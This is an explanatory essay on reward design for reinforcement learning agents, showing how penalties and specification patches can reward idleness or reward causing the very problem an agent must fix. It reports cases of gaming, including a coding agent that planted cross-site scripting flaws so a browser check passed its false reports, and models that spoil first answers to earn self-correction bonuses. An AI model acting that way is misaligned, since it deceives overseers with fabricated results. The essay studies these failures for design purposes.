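DeepLTL had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on all 16 tasks. It was the fastest on 13 of them, excluding one method that never completed one of the tasks. Speed needs to be read together with success rate. In the FlatWorld row, GCRL-LTL finished in half as many steps but failed in more than a third of the episodes. If the average covers only successful episodes, as seems likely, a method can look fast because it completes only the easy ones.

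Jackermeier and Abate also tested tasks of the form GF p, where the agent must keep returning to certain places. They counted completed cycles per episode, since a finite test can't show whether an agent would continue forever. DeepLTL completed more cycles than GCRL-LTL on all six tasks. On one LetterWorld task, it averaged 17.8 cycles against 6.7, and on one ZoneEnv task, 4.2 against 3.1. Cycle counts capture differences in speed that don't affect whether GF p is satisfied, but like any count, they can be gamed if the agent finds a trivial way to complete a cycle.

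These experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from discounting. GCRL-LTL completes one subtask at a time without considering where the next one is, while DeepLTL considers the whole task, which alone would save steps. Jackermeier and Abate explain how to combine DeepLTL with eventual discounting but leave the experiment to future work. Comparing the same agent under both kinds of discounting would show how much delay eventual discounting permits in practice.

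### How a deadline makes avoidance pay

All of these tools affect what the agent does once it has an obligation, but they can also make avoiding the obligation more attractive. Suppose the designer adds a deadline to the leak rule and only 60% of repairs succeed in time. The score for inspecting then drops from 0.97 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, while waiting still scores 1.

| Share of repairs completed in time | Inspect | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
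|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1 | 0.21 |

Training is also more likely to detect a larger advantage. In a batch of 100 episodes, chance typically moves the inspecting robot's success rate by about 0.02 when its true value is 0.97, so an advantage of 0.03 is hard to see. When the true value is 0.88, chance typically moves the rate by about 0.03, so the advantage of 0.12 is easy to see.

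Discounting the leak rule has a similar effect. Suppose λ is 0.95, a leak registers two steps into the episode and a successful repair takes two more steps. By the definitions of Alur, Bastani and colleagues, the robot scores 0.91 if the repair succeeds and 0.10 if it fails. Averaged over episodes with and without leaks, inspecting scores 0.95 and waiting still scores 1. Discounting is meant to speed up the repair, but the discount on "always" also rewards the robot for inspecting late. If the robot never repairs the leak, it scores 0.10 when the leak registers after two steps and 0.60 when the leak registers after 18.

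The deadline works as intended if the robot can't avoid the trigger. If the label `leak` were true whenever a leak existed, inspecting would still be better than waiting (0.88 versus 0.7). Adding `F inspect` also restores the right order.

But F inspect leaves the robot free to choose what to inspect. Suppose it can inspect either an old pipe, which leaks with probability 0.3, or a new one, which leaks with probability 0.05. If 90% of repairs succeed in time, the probability of avoiding a missed repair deadline is 0.995 with the new pipe and 0.97 with the old one. If a tighter deadline reduces the repair success rate to 60%, the probabilities fall to 0.98 and 0.88. The old pipe is the one that needs checking, but the tighter deadline increases the advantage of choosing the new one from 0.025 to 0.10.

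## Do penalties for idleness and elapsed time make agents act?

A designer can also penalize the agent for wasting time without changing the formula. A step penalty is a fixed negative reward at every time step. An inactivity penalty applies only when the agent counts as idle, such as when it chooses a null action ("do nothing") or doesn't move. Textbooks often describe a third device, the living reward, which is a fixed reward per step that can have either sign. A negative living reward is a step penalty, while a positive one rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) use a living reward in a small grid where the big rewards come at the end.

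### Episodes of equal length

The maintenance robot's episodes last 20 steps, so a penalty of c per step lowers every policy's score by 20c. Waiting scores 1 − 20c and inspecting scores 0.97 − 20c, so waiting stays 0.03 ahead however large c is.

A penalty of c per step also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged on runs that never end. With a discount factor of γ, the penalties add up to c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) for every policy. If the designer uses the average reward per step instead, every policy's average falls by c. A step penalty can therefore change which policy is best only if the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts.

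### The useful range in the leak example

Suppose the robot's episode ends at step 8 if it completes an inspection round, including any repair, but still lasts 20 steps if it waits. Inspecting now scores 0.97 − 8c and waiting scores 1 − 20c, so inspecting is better when c is greater than 0.03/12 = 0.0025.

There is also an upper limit on c if the robot can end the episode by failing. Suppose it can drive off a ledge at step 1, which counts as a failure and scores −c. Driving off the ledge beats inspecting when 7c > 0.97, or when c is above about 0.139. Between these two limits, inspecting is the best of the three policies.

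The range disappears if the robot can end the episode at step 1 and still pass, perhaps by switching itself off before any leak registers. Doing so scores 1 − c, which is 0.03 + 7c more than inspecting, so a larger penalty only widens the gap.

| Policy | Score | c = 0.002 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 − 20c | 0.960 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| Inspect, then repair any leak | 0.97 − 8c | 0.954 | 0.89 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
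| Drive off the ledge | −c | −0.002 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Switch off at once | 1 − c | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The designer could keep penalizing the robot until step 20 unless it has completed a round. Switching off would then score 1 − 20c, the same as waiting, and the limit of 0.0025 would apply again. But this needs a label for a completed round, and a designer with that label could simply require the round in the formula.

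Other shortcuts can narrow the range. If any repair attempt ended the episode, the robot could loosen the valve and attempt the repair by step 3, for a score of 0.90 − 3c. If an honest round still took eight steps on average, loosening the valve would score higher once c exceeded 0.07/5 = 0.014. A penalty strong enough to stop the robot from waiting could then lead it to cause leaks.

### How the living reward changes a gridworld policy

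The best-known illustration of these limits comes from the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Making Complex Decisions* describes a grid four squares wide and three high. One exit is worth +1, and the exit directly below it is worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.1 each. The best policy depends on the reward for each step spent outside the exits:

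| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risks, even if that means walking into a wall many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

These figures come from the third edition, and other editions give different ones. Six other policies are optimal at values in between. At −0.04, for example, the agent takes the long way round from one square where a shortcut would bring it close to the −1 exit.

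The first threshold comes from the square beside the −1 exit, which is one step from that exit and two steps from the +1 exit. The +1 exit gives 2 more reward but takes one extra step to reach, so without the slips the agent would choose the −1 exit only if the penalty per step exceeded 2. The slips lower this threshold to about 1.63.

For a specification such as "reach the goal and never enter the hazard", the middle rows matter more. An agent penalized 0.1 per step accepts a risk of entering the hazard that an agent penalized 0.01 per step avoids. Raising the step penalty therefore lowers the probability of satisfying the specification well before it makes the agent give up on the goal.

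### Agents that end early and agents that never finish

A reward can contain a step penalty that nobody intended. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. A classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent receives more reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Choosing between them is like choosing the sign of a living reward, because the agent receives zero after the episode ends.

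With the positive version, the agent can score higher by looping between states than by going straight to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with three states, where the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The step back earns almost nothing because the expert never takes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first step twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route scores higher only if the first step earns less than about 2% as much as the last one. In their example the rewards are about 0.3 and 0.477, so the first step earns 63% as much and the loop scores higher.

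They also tested how well an agent could do from the reward's sign alone. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping, they replaced the trained classifier with one that always returned 0.5, so the agent had no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step. It still scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that directly copied the expert's actions. An engineer who saw only the score might credit the imitation method for behavior the agent learned from a constant reward for staying alive.

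The same positive reward failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. The arm completely failed to reproduce the expert's policy, even with 600 demonstrations.

Negative rewards cause the opposite problem, in which the agent ends the episode as soon as possible to stop losing reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. It can also appear temporarily when rewards can be either positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that an untrained agent is easy to tell apart from an expert, so its early rewards are mostly negative and it often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

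Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, reaching that state looks like expert behaviour and earns reward. This made the robot arm learn quickly from human demonstrations. However, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that the remedy doesn't distinguish between endings, so it can still hinder learning when only some of them complete the task. The maintenance robot has this problem too, because finishing a round, switching off and driving off a ledge all end the episode.

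### Why a step penalty can speed up learning

A step penalty also affects how an agent explores, even when it doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) studies agents that start with no knowledge and must find a goal. Earlier work had concluded that this could take exponentially long in many cases, but the paper proves that a simple change to the rewards or the starting estimates avoids this. Their longer paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), gives tight bounds for two versions of Q-learning and shows how they depend on the layout of the states. These are worst-case proofs, so they don't measure how much time a typical agent saves.

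*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) summarises how a goal reward compares with a step penalty. If the agent gets +1 at the goal and nothing before it, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the agent instead gets a penalty of 1 per step until it reaches the goal, a number of steps proportional to |A||S|² is enough, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

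The difference comes from the agent's initial estimates. Suppose they are all zero. Under the goal reward, they stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so it has no reason to prefer one action over another. Under the penalty, an action's estimate falls below zero once the agent has tried it. Untried actions then have higher estimates, so the agent works through them instead of wandering.

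For example, in a corridor of 20 squares, one of two actions might move the agent forward and the other send it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about two million steps on average. For an agent that receives a step penalty, |A||S|² is only about 800.

A step penalty also makes small delays easier to detect when the agent discounts future reward. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* measures the gap in value between the best action and the next best in one test environment with a discount factor of 0.95. The gap was 0.0024 with the goal reward, 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0509 with both. The penalty's gap is about 20 times the goal reward's, which matches 1/(1 − 0.95), so noise in a learning algorithm's estimates is less likely to hide it.

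So a step penalty might help the waiting robot discover inspection even in fixed 20-step episodes. Each time the robot waits, the penalty lowers its estimate of the value of waiting, and it tries something else. But its estimates eventually include the reward for a vacuous pass too, and once they are accurate, waiting is again worth 0.03 more than inspecting.

### Minimum-time rewards on real robots

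In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a step penalty can produce good behaviour. They studied minimum-time tasks, where the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. Their main test was Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that must move its fingertip to a target and stay there.

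They compared three rewards, with 30 training runs each:

- The guiding reward charged the arm for its distance from the target and paid 1 per step on the target.
- The contact reward paid 1 per step on the target and nothing elsewhere.
- The minimum-time reward was −1 per step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped moving.

The first two used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps. Agents trained with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly and less steadily, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and stayed there longer. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the guiding reward than agents trained with it.

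The minimum-time and contact rewards rank policies in the same order when the arm reaches the target and stays there, because the contact reward then equals a constant minus 1 for each step away from the target. This result therefore doesn't show that the two rewards have different best policies. Most of the difference between their results probably comes from how the agents learned, including the requirement to stop, which the other agents struggled to meet.

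Vasan and colleagues also prevented the agent from escaping the penalty by running out of time. When the arm reached the time limit, it moved to a new starting position, but the target and the episode stayed the same. The time needed to reset also counted against the agent's score. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that timed out three times and then reached the target in 25 steps would score −385. Reaching the target was the only way to stop the losses, whereas the maintenance robot may have several ways to end its episode.

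But an agent that never reaches the goal gets −1 at every step and learns nothing about where the goal is. Vasan and colleagues found that success depended on how often an untrained agent reached the goal by chance, and used ten times in 20,000 steps as a rule of thumb. The time limit affects how often this happens. One arm reached the goal by chance about 13 times on average with limits of 3 or 6 seconds, but fewer than 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds.

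With suitable limits, two robot arms and two mobile robots learned to reach targets from camera images, in five runs each of 60,000 to 160,000 steps. On the arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, so the large gains in simulation may not carry over to real hardware.

### Penalising idleness itself

An inactivity penalty seems to solve the problem with fixed-length episodes, since busy and idle agents no longer receive the same total penalty. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of d for each idle step in its 20-step episode, and an inspection round takes eight steps.

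| Policy | Idle steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 1 − 20d |
| Inspect for 8 steps, then wait | 12 | 0.97 − 12d |
| Inspect for 8 steps, then drive in circles | 0 | 0.97 |
| Drive in circles | 0 | 1 |

If the robot could only wait or inspect, inspecting would be better once d exceeded 0.03/8 = 0.00375. But the robot can also drive in circles, which avoids both the penalty and any risk of finding a leak, so no value of d makes inspecting better than circling. The penalty makes the robot move around and wear out its wheels instead of standing still, but it still finds no leaks.

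A robot can pass a stricter test for idleness and still not do its task. If the designer penalises null actions, the robot can turn left and right. The oscillating agent described earlier would also have avoided this penalty. If the designer measures how far the robot has travelled from its position five steps earlier, the robot can drive in a larger circle.

Penalizing movement as well doesn't help. The agent can pass with the smallest penalty by driving in circles if moving is penalized less than standing still, or by waiting if moving is penalized more. In both cases, a useless policy scores at least 0.03 higher than inspecting.

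Some designers have good reasons to penalise movement. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a goalkeeper agent with unlimited stamina, which could save more shots by moving more than a human would. Its designers penalised noisy movements to make the agent look human, and also rewarded it for playing near the middle line. Combining such penalties with a conditional rule like the leak rule would make idling more attractive.

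Another option is to penalise idleness only while an obligation is outstanding, which the leak automaton can detect. This discourages the robot from putting off a repair. But a robot that never registers a leak never incurs this penalty, so the change also gives it slightly more reason not to look for leaks.

### Idle members of a team

When several agents share one reward, an agent can be idle because its teammates are doing the work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this the lazy-agent problem and credits the idea to a 2017 paper by Sunehag and colleagues. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration can interfere with the first and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay inactive. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that agents that behave badly still receive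 the shared reward as long as others behave well.

A formula with a progress obligation can also reward idleness. Suppose two maintenance robots look after one pipe each and share the specification F inspect ∧ G(leak → F fix). If only the first robot inspects, the team scores 0.97. If both inspect, the team scores 0.97² ≈ 0.94, because either repair can fail. The team therefore scores higher when the second robot stays idle. Giving each robot its own label, as in F inspect_A ∧ F inspect_B, would fix this, but a shared step penalty in fixed-length episodes would not, because it lowers both scores by the same amount.

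In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) estimate whether each agent's observations caused the team's reward, and penalise agents whose observations didn't. They report better team results and more capable individual agents. It is harder for an agent to pass this test by moving pointlessly than to pass a test for null actions that way, because the movement has to be connected to the team's success.

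*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to rank states and turns the rankings into a reward for each agent. In one episode of a simulated rescue task, an agent received positive reward for turning towards the right target, but negative reward at two steps when its teammate made significant progress while it did nothing special. The researchers suggest that the negative reward discourages laziness. The same reward could also penalise an agent for sensibly staying out of the way, and a single episode can't show how often that happens.

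### Length costs for language models

A language model's output determines when the episode ends, so a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) works like a step penalty with variable episode length. This penalty can make the model concise, but it can also train the model to stop before solving hard problems.

*s³* (2026), which trains teams of language models to solve problems together, avoids this by charging only teams that succeed:

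R = S × (1 − λ × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.25. A successful team receives a reward between 0.75 and 1, depending on how much it wrote, and an unsuccessful team receives 0 regardless of length. If the length penalty also applied to failures, a team that was going to fail could increase its reward by up to 0.25 by quitting immediately.

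Any single success therefore earns more than any failure, but a team that succeeds more often can still earn less on average. A team that always succeeds and always uses its full allowance averages 0.75. A team that succeeds 80% of the time and uses a tenth of its allowance averages 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.78, so training would favour the second team. With λ at 0.05, the averages would be 0.95 and about 0.80, and training would favour the first.

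Penalizing elapsed time only when the agent succeeds also depends on a success check that an idle agent can't pass. This rule would stop the maintenance robot from driving off the ledge, because a failure would score 0 however quickly it happened. But the robot that switches off at step 1 passes the check, so it would be penalized for only one step and get the highest score.

### When potential-based shaping is safer

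A bonus for progress can encourage activity without penalizing elapsed time, but an agent can exploit an ordinary bonus by repeating the same progress. Suppose the robot earns 0.1 for each step that brings it closer to a pipe. It can step back and forth for 20 steps and collect the bonus ten times, earning as much reward as it would for satisfying the specification. Kostrikov and colleagues note that Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of looping in 1999.

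Potential-based shaping, the kind Bacchiani used, removes the loophole because moving away subtracts the same 0.1 that moving closer adds. When episodes can end at different times, the designer also has to give every ending the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise the robot could get a bonus by switching off next to the pipe.

This shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so it can't make the waiting robot inspect. It is the safer choice when the formula already ranks policies correctly and the agent only needs help finding the best one. Adding F inspect to the leak rule makes the formula rank policies correctly, because waiting and switching off then both fail.

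F inspect also makes a step penalty easier to set. The lower limit of 0.0025 no longer applies, because any c above zero discourages delay. The upper limit of about 0.139 remains, because a larger penalty would still make it better to fail at step 1.

But even a penalty well below that limit can make the robot less reliable. Suppose a hurried inspection round takes five steps instead of eight and satisfies the specification with probability 0.95 instead of 0.97. The hurried round scores higher once the per-step penalty c exceeds 0.02/3, or about 0.007. The penalty is appropriate if saving three steps is worth a two-percentage-point drop in reliability. If it isn't, potential-based shaping can speed up learning without encouraging the robot to rush.

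## What happens when the specification requires the trigger to occur?

A designer who wants the repair clause to matter can simply require a leak:

F leak ∧ G(leak → F fix)

A trace without a leak now fails, so the waiting robot scores 0. The inspecting robot passes only if it finds a leak and the repair works, which has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The robot that loosens the valve always has a leak to repair, so it still scores 0.9.

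| Policy | Original rule | With F leak added | Average number of leaks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Inspect, then repair any leak | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Loosen the valve, then repair it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Inspect, and loosen the valve if there is no leak | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The patch stops the robot from waiting, but the robot now does best by causing leaks. Loosening the valve straight away leaves the building worse off than doing nothing would. The robot uses its only parts on the valve, so the hidden leaks keep running (0.3 per episode on average), and one valve repair in ten fails.

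### Why every optimal policy creates leaks

The robot has parts for one repair attempt, which works 90% of the time, so no policy can score above 0.9. To reach 0.9, a policy needs a leak to register in every episode. The pipes are sound in 70% of episodes, and in those episodes only the valve can produce a leak. Every optimal policy therefore loosens the valve in all of them.

A policy that inspects first and then loosens the valve in a fraction x of the episodes with sound pipes scores 0.27 + 0.63x, so training pushes x towards 1. Under the original rule, a policy that inspected in a fraction y of episodes scored 1 − 0.03y. The patch has replaced a slight incentive to skip inspections with an incentive 21 times as large to create leaks.

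The patched rule doesn't distinguish between the last two policies in the table, although one finds the hidden leaks and the other ignores them. If the designer also discounts delay, the robot does better by loosening the valve at once, because inspecting first takes longer. Loosening is probably also easier to learn, because an untrained robot that tries it and then attempts a repair gets rewarded nine times out of ten, compared with about one time in four for inspecting.

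### When it pays to cause a trigger

Suppose a trigger arises without the agent's help with probability q, and the agent responds successfully with probability r. An honest policy then scores qr. Suppose the agent can also cause a trigger itself and respond to it, with an overall success probability of s. If it does so whenever no natural trigger has appeared, its score rises to

qr + (1 − q)s

The extra term is positive unless triggers already arise in every episode or the agent never succeeds with triggers it creates itself. So an agent gains from even a modest ability to create a trigger, provided it can tell that none has occurred and still has time to act.

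If the agent handles its own triggers better than natural ones, it gains by ignoring the natural ones. It seems likely to handle them better in practice, since it knows where and when they will appear. Suppose valve repairs succeed 99% of the time and pipe repairs 90%. The robot then scores 0.99 by loosening the valve at once, but only 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.963 by inspecting first and using the valve as a fallback.

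### One leak, a reward per repair, or a success rate

The formula F leak requires only one leak. After the robot has loosened and repaired the valve, further leaks can only lower its score, so it again has an incentive to avoid triggers. If it then inspects the pipes, it may find a hidden leak that it has no parts left to repair. Inspecting therefore lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

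An agent can also satisfy a one-time requirement in a perfunctory way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes language-model agents that call a required tool but don't use what it returns. For example, an agent might run a search and then guess the answer anyway.

A reward for each completed repair has no such ceiling. Suppose the robot has plenty of parts, and loosening the valve and attempting a repair take one step each. In 20 steps it can complete about nine repairs, for a reward of about 9. A robot that repairs only leaks it didn't cause averages at most 0.3, because only 30% of episodes contain such a leak.

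Russell and Norvig (1995) describe the same problem in the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook with the grid example. If a cleaning agent is scored on how much dirt it cleans up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. They advise measuring how clean the floor is, though they admit that this is harder than weighing dirt. For the maintenance robot, the equivalent is to count the leaks that remain at the end of the episode, as in the last column of the table. The inspecting robot ranks first by that count, but the designer needs a way to detect hidden leaks.

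The designer might try to cancel this gain by penalizing each leak that registers. With a penalty of 1 per leak and a reward of 1 per repair, a robot with parts for one attempt averages 0 for waiting, −0.03 for inspecting and −0.10 for loosening the valve. Each score is exactly 1 lower than under the original rule, so the robot goes back to waiting. If a smaller penalty leaves each leak with a positive average reward, the robot gains by creating more leaks. Because the penalty is the same for leaks the robot finds and leaks it creates, it can't by itself encourage the robot to look for leaks without also encouraging it to create them.

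A designer could instead score the robot on the share of registered leaks that it repairs, the confidence measure from process mining. Inspecting pipes and loosening the valve then both score 0.9, and the score depends on how easy the leaks are to repair, not on how often they occur. If valve repairs succeed 99% of the time, a robot can score 0.99 by loosening the valve in one episode in a thousand and waiting in the rest. Even without a valve, it could raise its score by inspecting only pipes that are easy to reach.

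Researchers have seen something similar when one program chooses the tasks and benefits if another does well on them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes an experiment with PAIRED, a training method from 2020. In PAIRED, a program sets challenges for two agents, one of which is its partner, and gets more reward the further its partner outscores the other agent. In a robotics version, the program chose forces to apply to the agents' joints. It appeared to make things easier for its partner and apply noticeably stronger forces to the other agent, and training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how the program told the agents apart.

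### What trained agents have done

In the best-known early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Early experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning reward each time it headed back towards the goal. This isn't quite a trigger and a response, but it has the same flaw as a reward per repair, because the agent can undo its work without penalty and then earn reward for redoing it.

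Some agents can earn more reward just by letting a trigger recur. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In a StarCraft II benchmark from 2019, designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields regrow, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of killing the units. Sparing the units allowed the StarCraft agents to keep earning reward, whereas the boat had no influence on whether its targets returned.

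Another case more closely resembles loosening the valve, and it includes a comparison with the reward removed. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a game in which the player travels between cities and fights battles with a team of creatures. The agents earned a reward whenever a creature regained health but received no penalty when it lost health. Restoring one creature from empty to full health earned 2.5, more than the 2 for winning an important battle or completing a step in the story.

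Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Both creatures have a move that drains the opponent's health, so the battles went on almost indefinitely and Bulbasaur kept regaining health. The agents took Bulbasaur to a healing centre before it fainted, which earned another reward. The table shows averages over five training runs per setting, including runs with the two other starting creatures. Cerulean City is one of the later milestones.

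| Starting creature | Heals per episode, with heal reward | Heals per episode, without | Reached Cerulean City, with heal reward | Reached Cerulean City, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur | 399 | 9 | 0% | 26% |
| Charmander | 26 | 3 | 53% | 88% |
| Squirtle | 13 | 1 | 85% | 91% |

With Charmander, the agent in at least one of the five runs fought wild creatures near the player's home and went to the player's mother for healing. Agents with Squirtle mostly didn't exploit the reward, probably because they had no equally easy way to lose and regain health.

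Removing the reward also caused a problem, because agents almost stopped visiting healing centres. The player restarts at these centres after losing a battle, so agents that lost had to walk back from the beginning of the game. In a version with faster text and no battle animations, the share of agents that reached Cerulean City fell from 93% to 73%. Pleines and colleagues conclude that removing the heal reward generally made performance worse, although their results vary a lot between runs and the table shows gains for all three creatures on this one milestone.

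### Language models that create the problem

Training a language model to correct its mistakes creates the same opportunity, since a wrong first answer is the trigger and a right second answer is the response. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, warn that a model can spoil its first answer so that there is something to correct. They report seeing this in their own codebase but give no figures.

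The size of the incentive depends on the reward. SCoRe, an earlier method that they reimplemented, gives 1 for each correct answer and, in its second training stage, adds ten times the improvement from the first answer to the second. In that stage, a model that is right both times earns 2, while one that is wrong and then right earns 0 + 1 + 10 = 11.

Abbasloo and Cheng use a different reward for their own method, in which the model argues against its first answer before giving a final one. A correct first answer earns 1. A correct final answer also earns 1, or 2 if the first answer and the opposing one were both wrong. Leaving aside a smaller reward for judging the opposing answer correctly, a model that is right both times earns 2. A model that deliberately gets its first answer wrong earns at most 2, or at most 1 if the opposing answer is right, so it gains nothing from the mistake.

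Even so, the SCoRe models didn't obviously take advantage of their much larger incentive. Their first-answer accuracy rose during training from 53.3% to 55.3% with one base model and from 27.0% to 32.9% with another. SCoRe also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which may have held the exploit back. The other training methods reached about 37% on the second base model, but SCoRe's results varied too much between runs to show that the bonus caused the gap. A fairly short training run may not learn to manufacture the trigger, even when the reward favours doing so.

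The clearest recent example of an agent planting a problem comes from computer security. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) to look for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run a script in another user's browser. The agent had access to each application's source code and server, and an automatic check confirmed a flaw if a script ran in a browser.

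The agent often changed the database or files on the server directly so that the script would run. It could also edit the application and then report the flaw it had added. On 27 applications it produced 111 reports that passed the check, but only 10 were real. When Lyu and colleagues reset the application before each check, the agent produced 67 passing reports, 13 of them real, so false reports fell from 101 to 54. The remaining 54 had other causes, such as running the script directly in the browser that performed the check.

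The researchers prompted this agent but didn't train it on the check, so the results show that a capable agent can manufacture a trigger without thousands of episodes of practice, but not what reinforcement learning would produce. Before the browser check was added, the agent judged its own work and made only 11 reports, 5 of them real. The check doubled the number of real flaws reported, but it also gave the agent a target it could meet without finding one.

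### When requiring the trigger is harmless

If the agent has no influence on the trigger, adding F trigger can't encourage it to cause the trigger. Suppose the robot can't touch the valve, and the label leak is true whenever a leak physically exists. Adding F leak then lowers the score for waiting from 0.7 to 0 and the score for inspecting from 0.97 to 0.27. Both fall by 0.7, the probability that there is no leak, so inspecting still scores higher, as it did without the patch.

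The patch is most useful when the agent can reveal a trigger but not create one. Suppose again that a leak registers only if the robot inspects, and that the valve is still out of reach. Under the original rule, waiting scores 1 and inspecting scores 0.97. The patch changes these scores to 0 and 0.27, so the robot does better by inspecting. It also does better by inspecting the pipe that is more likely to leak. With F inspect, the robot scored higher for inspecting the new pipe, which leaks with probability 0.05, than the old one, which leaks with probability 0.3. With F leak, inspecting the old pipe scores 0.27 and inspecting the new one scores 0.045.

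Even a robot that inspects perfectly fails this specification whenever the pipes have no leaks. A designer who sees a satisfaction probability of 0.27 therefore has to know how common leaks are to tell whether the robot is doing well. Reward is also scarcer than under the original rule, which may slow learning.

If the agent can cause the trigger, the patch may still be safe if doing so costs enough. Suppose the designer subtracts k each time the robot loosens the valve:

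| Policy | Score | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, then repair any leak | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Loosen the valve at once | 0.9 − k | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Inspect, and loosen the valve if there is no leak | 0.9 − 0.7k | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

A penalty of 0.7 stops the robot from loosening the valve straight away, but the robot still gains by loosening it after an inspection that finds nothing. Only a penalty above 0.9 removes the incentive, because a robot that would otherwise fail gains 0.9 by causing a leak. The designer also needs a way to detect that the robot loosened the valve.

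Penalties that are already part of the task are less dependable. With a reward per repair, suppose each registered leak is worth v on average, inspecting lowers the agent's return by i, and loosening the valve lowers it by k. The agent gains from inspecting if 0.3v is greater than i, and loses by loosening the valve if v is less than k. Both can hold only if k is more than 3.3 times i. If time is the only penalty, k is probably smaller than i, since turning a valve is quicker than checking the pipes.

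Finally, causing the trigger may be part of the task. If a robot has to go through a door in every episode, requiring it to open the door and then close it simply describes the task. In FrozenLake, requiring agents to visit the square labelled "act" would have made every successful agent exercise the reset clause without lengthening its route.

The same patch would be a mistake for the drone carrying a heart for transplant, because it would send the drone over the playground on every flight.

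## Can the trigger be kept out of the agent's control?

If a rule requires a leak, a robot that can loosen its own valve can benefit by causing one, so the designer may want to keep leaks out of the robot's control. Researchers in reactive synthesis have worked on a closely related problem. They build controllers automatically from formulas of the form "assumptions → guarantees", where the assumptions are about the environment. A controller can satisfy such a formula by making the assumptions fail.

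Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### Four aims for a controller

Bloem and colleagues propose that a good controller should do four things:

- Be correct: meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy: meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
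- Never give up: if no strategy works against every environment, still try to succeed against the ones that allow it.
- Cooperate: let the environment meet the assumptions, or help it to.

The usual formula covers only correctness. The table shows how Bloem and colleagues score the four possible outcomes under the usual formula and under two of the other aims. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

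| Assumptions | Guarantees | Usual formula | Don't be lazy | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
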